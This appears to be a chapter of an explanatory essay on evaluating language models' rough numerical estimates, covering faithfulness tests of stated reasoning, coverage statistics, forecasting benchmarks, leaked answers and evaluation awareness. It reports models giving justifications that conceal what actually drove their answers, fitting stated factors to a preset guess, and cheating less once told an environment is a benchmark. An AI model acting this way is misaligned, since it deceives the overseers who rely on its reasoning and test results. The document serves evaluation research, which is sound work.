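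In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI writes that the model can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, including tasks that require an immediate number. But OpenAI had no plans to let users switch reasoning off, so only the company could properly test the model's direct answers. Explicit estimates may help on fewer questions as direct answers improve, so testers would have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

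### Do the stated steps produce the answer?

A more accurate answer doesn't prove that the model got it from the steps it wrote. A tester can check this by doubling one factor. In the magazine estimate, the tester stops the model just after it writes that 1 in 50 owners would subscribe, changes this to 1 in 25 and lets it continue. The result should double from 156,000 copies to 312,000. If the model still arrives at about 156,000, it isn't using that factor.

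Removing a step is harder to interpret. Without the six issues a year, the result should fall to 26,000 copies, or the model should point out that something is missing. If the model still gives 156,000, it may have ignored its steps or filled in the missing factor without writing it down.

A model may choose its factors to fit a number it already has, as some models in Lehmann and colleagues' study seemed to do. Doubling a factor can't reveal this, but the tester can check for it by first getting a direct guess in a separate conversation. If the errors are independent and have the standard deviations used earlier (0.8 for direct answers and 0.5 for explicit estimates), the guess and the estimate should be within 25% of each other on only about 8% of questions. If they are that close on half of the questions, the model may be fitting its factors to its guess.

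Close agreement could also mean that both answers rely on the same knowledge. The tester can distinguish these explanations by supplying the guess. The publisher mentions expecting 50,000 copies in one conversation and 5 million in another, without giving a reason for either figure. If the model's estimate of the subscription rate is higher in the second conversation, the model is choosing factors to suit the total.

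OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-6 Astra, using tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. Some of these tests change one thing in the prompt, and a second model reads the reasoning and judges whether the change influenced the answer. In a test of how patients' opinions affect answers to health questions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Astra mentioned the influence in its final answers more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. It also wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none, which leaves a tester fewer steps to check.

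### Changing a step inside the network

A model can read a tester's edits to the text, so its answer may change even if it would normally have relied on some other internal computation. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this by changing the model's internal activity instead of the text. They gave two small models chains of two to six invented facts, such as "the r of X is Y", and asked them to state each intermediate result before answering.

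For each step, the researchers also ran a version of the problem in which that step had a different result. They copied the internal activity from where the model produced this result into the corresponding place in the original run. If the model was using the step, its final answer should change to a particular word that they had worked out in advance. This test is stricter than checking whether the answer changes at all, since any damage to the network could change the answer.

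When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane inserted activity at a chosen place in Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the predicted word in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the same activity at a random place. Editing the text instead changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. They conclude that text editing overstates how often models use their stated steps, by 11.4 percentage points on matched cases.

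Part of that gap may come from the limits of their method. Even when they changed the internal activity for the original fact in the prompt, which the model needed to solve the problem, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. The true figure for stated steps could therefore be higher than 76.9%.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its steps less as problems got longer. Its share fell from 68.4% with two steps to 29.7% with six, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. Both models are tiny by current standards, and looking up invented facts is much simpler than choosing factors for an estimate. Still, failing the doubling test is stronger evidence than passing it.

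Training can weaken the link between steps and answers. Han and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers made models' reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without lowering their accuracy, as described in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). A developer who trains a model on the interval score should therefore run the doubling test before and after training. The paper also describes a finding that altering a step had no effect on the answer after a point 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, so the tester should double late factors as well as early ones.

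*Lie to Me* (2026) cites some evidence for decomposition from earlier research, in which splitting a question into smaller ones before answering made the final answer more consistent with the reasoning. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that would also suit the choice of method. The tester changes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. For example, if the model's stated reason for estimating explicitly is that no circulation figure exists, the tester can add a published figure to the prompt and see whether the model uses it.

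### How many questions a coverage test needs

Testers should report coverage separately for familiar and unfamiliar questions, since overall coverage of 90% could come from 78 hits on 80 familiar questions and only 12 on 20 unfamiliar ones. They should label the questions before seeing any results, or they may be tempted to call a question unfamiliar because the model missed it.

The standard error of measured coverage is

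√[p(1 − p)/n],

where p is the true coverage and n is the number of questions. At a true coverage of 90%, this is 3 percentage points with 100 questions and about 7 with 20. A perfectly calibrated model would get 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a measured coverage of 80% on 20 questions is weak evidence of a problem. On 100 questions, it would get 80 or fewer only about once in 500 tests.

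A tester needs about 85 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that true coverage is 80% instead of 90%. If true coverage is 85%, the tester needs more than 300 of each kind.

These numbers assume that the questions are independent, but a model that underestimates how common illness is may miss many questions about American health for the same reason. If 100 questions come in groups of ten, and the hits and misses within each group have a correlation of 0.2, they give only as much information as 36 independent questions, and the standard error is 5 points. Adding questions on new subjects is better than adding more on the same one, and repeating a question doesn't count as adding one.

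### Future events

The safest way to get answers that a model can't have seen is to ask about things that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench does this continuously. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. As the research group Epoch AI notes, nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts.

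ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Seventeen entries ranked ahead of the superforecasters on an early ranking that used only database questions.

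The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to use statistics to compare forecasts of different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed set of human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

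Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A forecaster could therefore do well by mostly copying the price. Someone comparing direct answers with explicit estimates should leave the price out, since it would make both methods look equally good.

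The published results don't show how much of the success of Cassi AI's system comes from breaking questions into smaller ones, and how much comes from searching for recent information or combining several models. ForecastBench collects probabilities, not ranges, so it can't yet measure coverage. The institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026. Forecasters answer these with values, such as the one that the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below, and two such values make a range.

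### New measurements and new statistics

Questions about future events take time to resolve and don't cover the present or the past. Testers can also collect unpublished data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI obtained 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked its models how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Such questions are fresh but hard to collect, and a coverage test with 21 of them would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

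New statistics like those of Renda and colleagues are easier to produce, because a computer can calculate thousands of them from one large survey. The tester should keep the questions and results private so that they don't end up in the training data of later models.

### Leaked answers and wrong answer keys

A fixed set of questions becomes a worse test of forecasting as newer models train on documents that contain the answers. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) gives this as the reason for updating ForecastBench continuously. One earlier set used questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and the latest models' training data already extended past those dates.

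Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured how much a comparison between models can be distorted when some have seen the answers in training. He asked 15 models for the probabilities of events from a prediction market. Large commercial models appeared to have a 35.8% advantage over small ones, but it shrank to 8.9% on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. Many of the small models had older training data, so they had fewer chances to see the answers to the earlier questions.

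If the answers to test questions leaked into a model's training data, a test comparing direct answers with explicit estimates would probably be biased towards direct answers. A model that has seen an answer can repeat it, whereas an explicit estimate still has to combine uncertain factors. The test could then lead a developer to discourage explicit estimates on real questions, where users need them because the answers won't have leaked.

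Web search can leak answers too. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a forecasting system that narrowly beat the superforecasters' median on past ForecastBench questions, although leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. If leaks are spread at random, a system that reads 20 results for each question has a 28% chance of seeing at least one leak per question. The tester can reduce the risk by giving the model a fixed archive of documents from before the event.

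The answer key needs checking as well, as the penny question in FermiEval shows. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and a good range always misses them, perfect 90% ranges will appear to contain the right answer only 85.5% of the time. Someone should independently recalculate a random sample of the answers. If a sample of 60 contains no mistakes, the error rate for the whole key is probably below 5%.

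The sample has to be random. If we check the answer key only for questions that models get wrong, corrections can only raise the models' scores, and mistakes in the key that happen to match a model's answer will remain.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results either way. A model might behave well because it expects its answers to be checked, or carelessly because it expects nothing to depend on them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public parameters and found that all of them distinguished internally between tests and ordinary use.

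Models' awareness of being tested seems to be a growing problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The safety organisation Apollo Research had tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. At the highest reasoning effort, the figure was 50.6%. OpenAI suggests that when models reason about how they will be graded on a test, the test should be treated much like one whose questions have leaked into the training data.

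*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how much this recognition can matter. peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat, then added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The share of attempts in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

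None of these studies involved rough estimates. A model that has learned to please its grader may estimate carefully only in tests. To check for this, testers can ask the same question in a quiz and in the middle of a long conversation about launching a magazine. They can also add a line about a benchmark to half of the prompts. If the line makes the model give wider ranges or make explicit estimates more often, the test results don't describe ordinary use.

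### Learning from ordinary use

Developers can also study the questions people actually ask, so that the wording, context and mix of subjects match real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-6 Astra write a new ending. A developer could do the same with conversations in which users asked for a quantity, and generate one ending by each method.

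Models can sometimes tell replayed conversations from real ones. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, although other models had written many of the originals. When OpenAI showed another model pairs of real and replayed endings and asked it to pick the real one, it chose the replayed ending 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

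Monitoring can show how often users ask unfamiliar questions, which a set of test questions can't. Suppose coverage is 90% on familiar questions and 60% on unfamiliar ones. Overall coverage is then 89.4% if 2% of users' questions are unfamiliar, but 81% if 30% are. Monitoring can also show whether the assistant stops giving ranges after an update, or starts writing long calculations for facts it could just state.

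It is much harder to learn from ordinary use whether the estimates were right, because most users never report the true figure. Those who do may write back mainly when the estimate was badly wrong, which would make the assistant seem less accurate than it is. A developer could pick a random sample of questions whose answers will become known later, such as next quarter's sales of a listed company, and look them up then. For the magazine, the developer would have to ask the publisher for permission to follow up and wait a year for the circulation figures.
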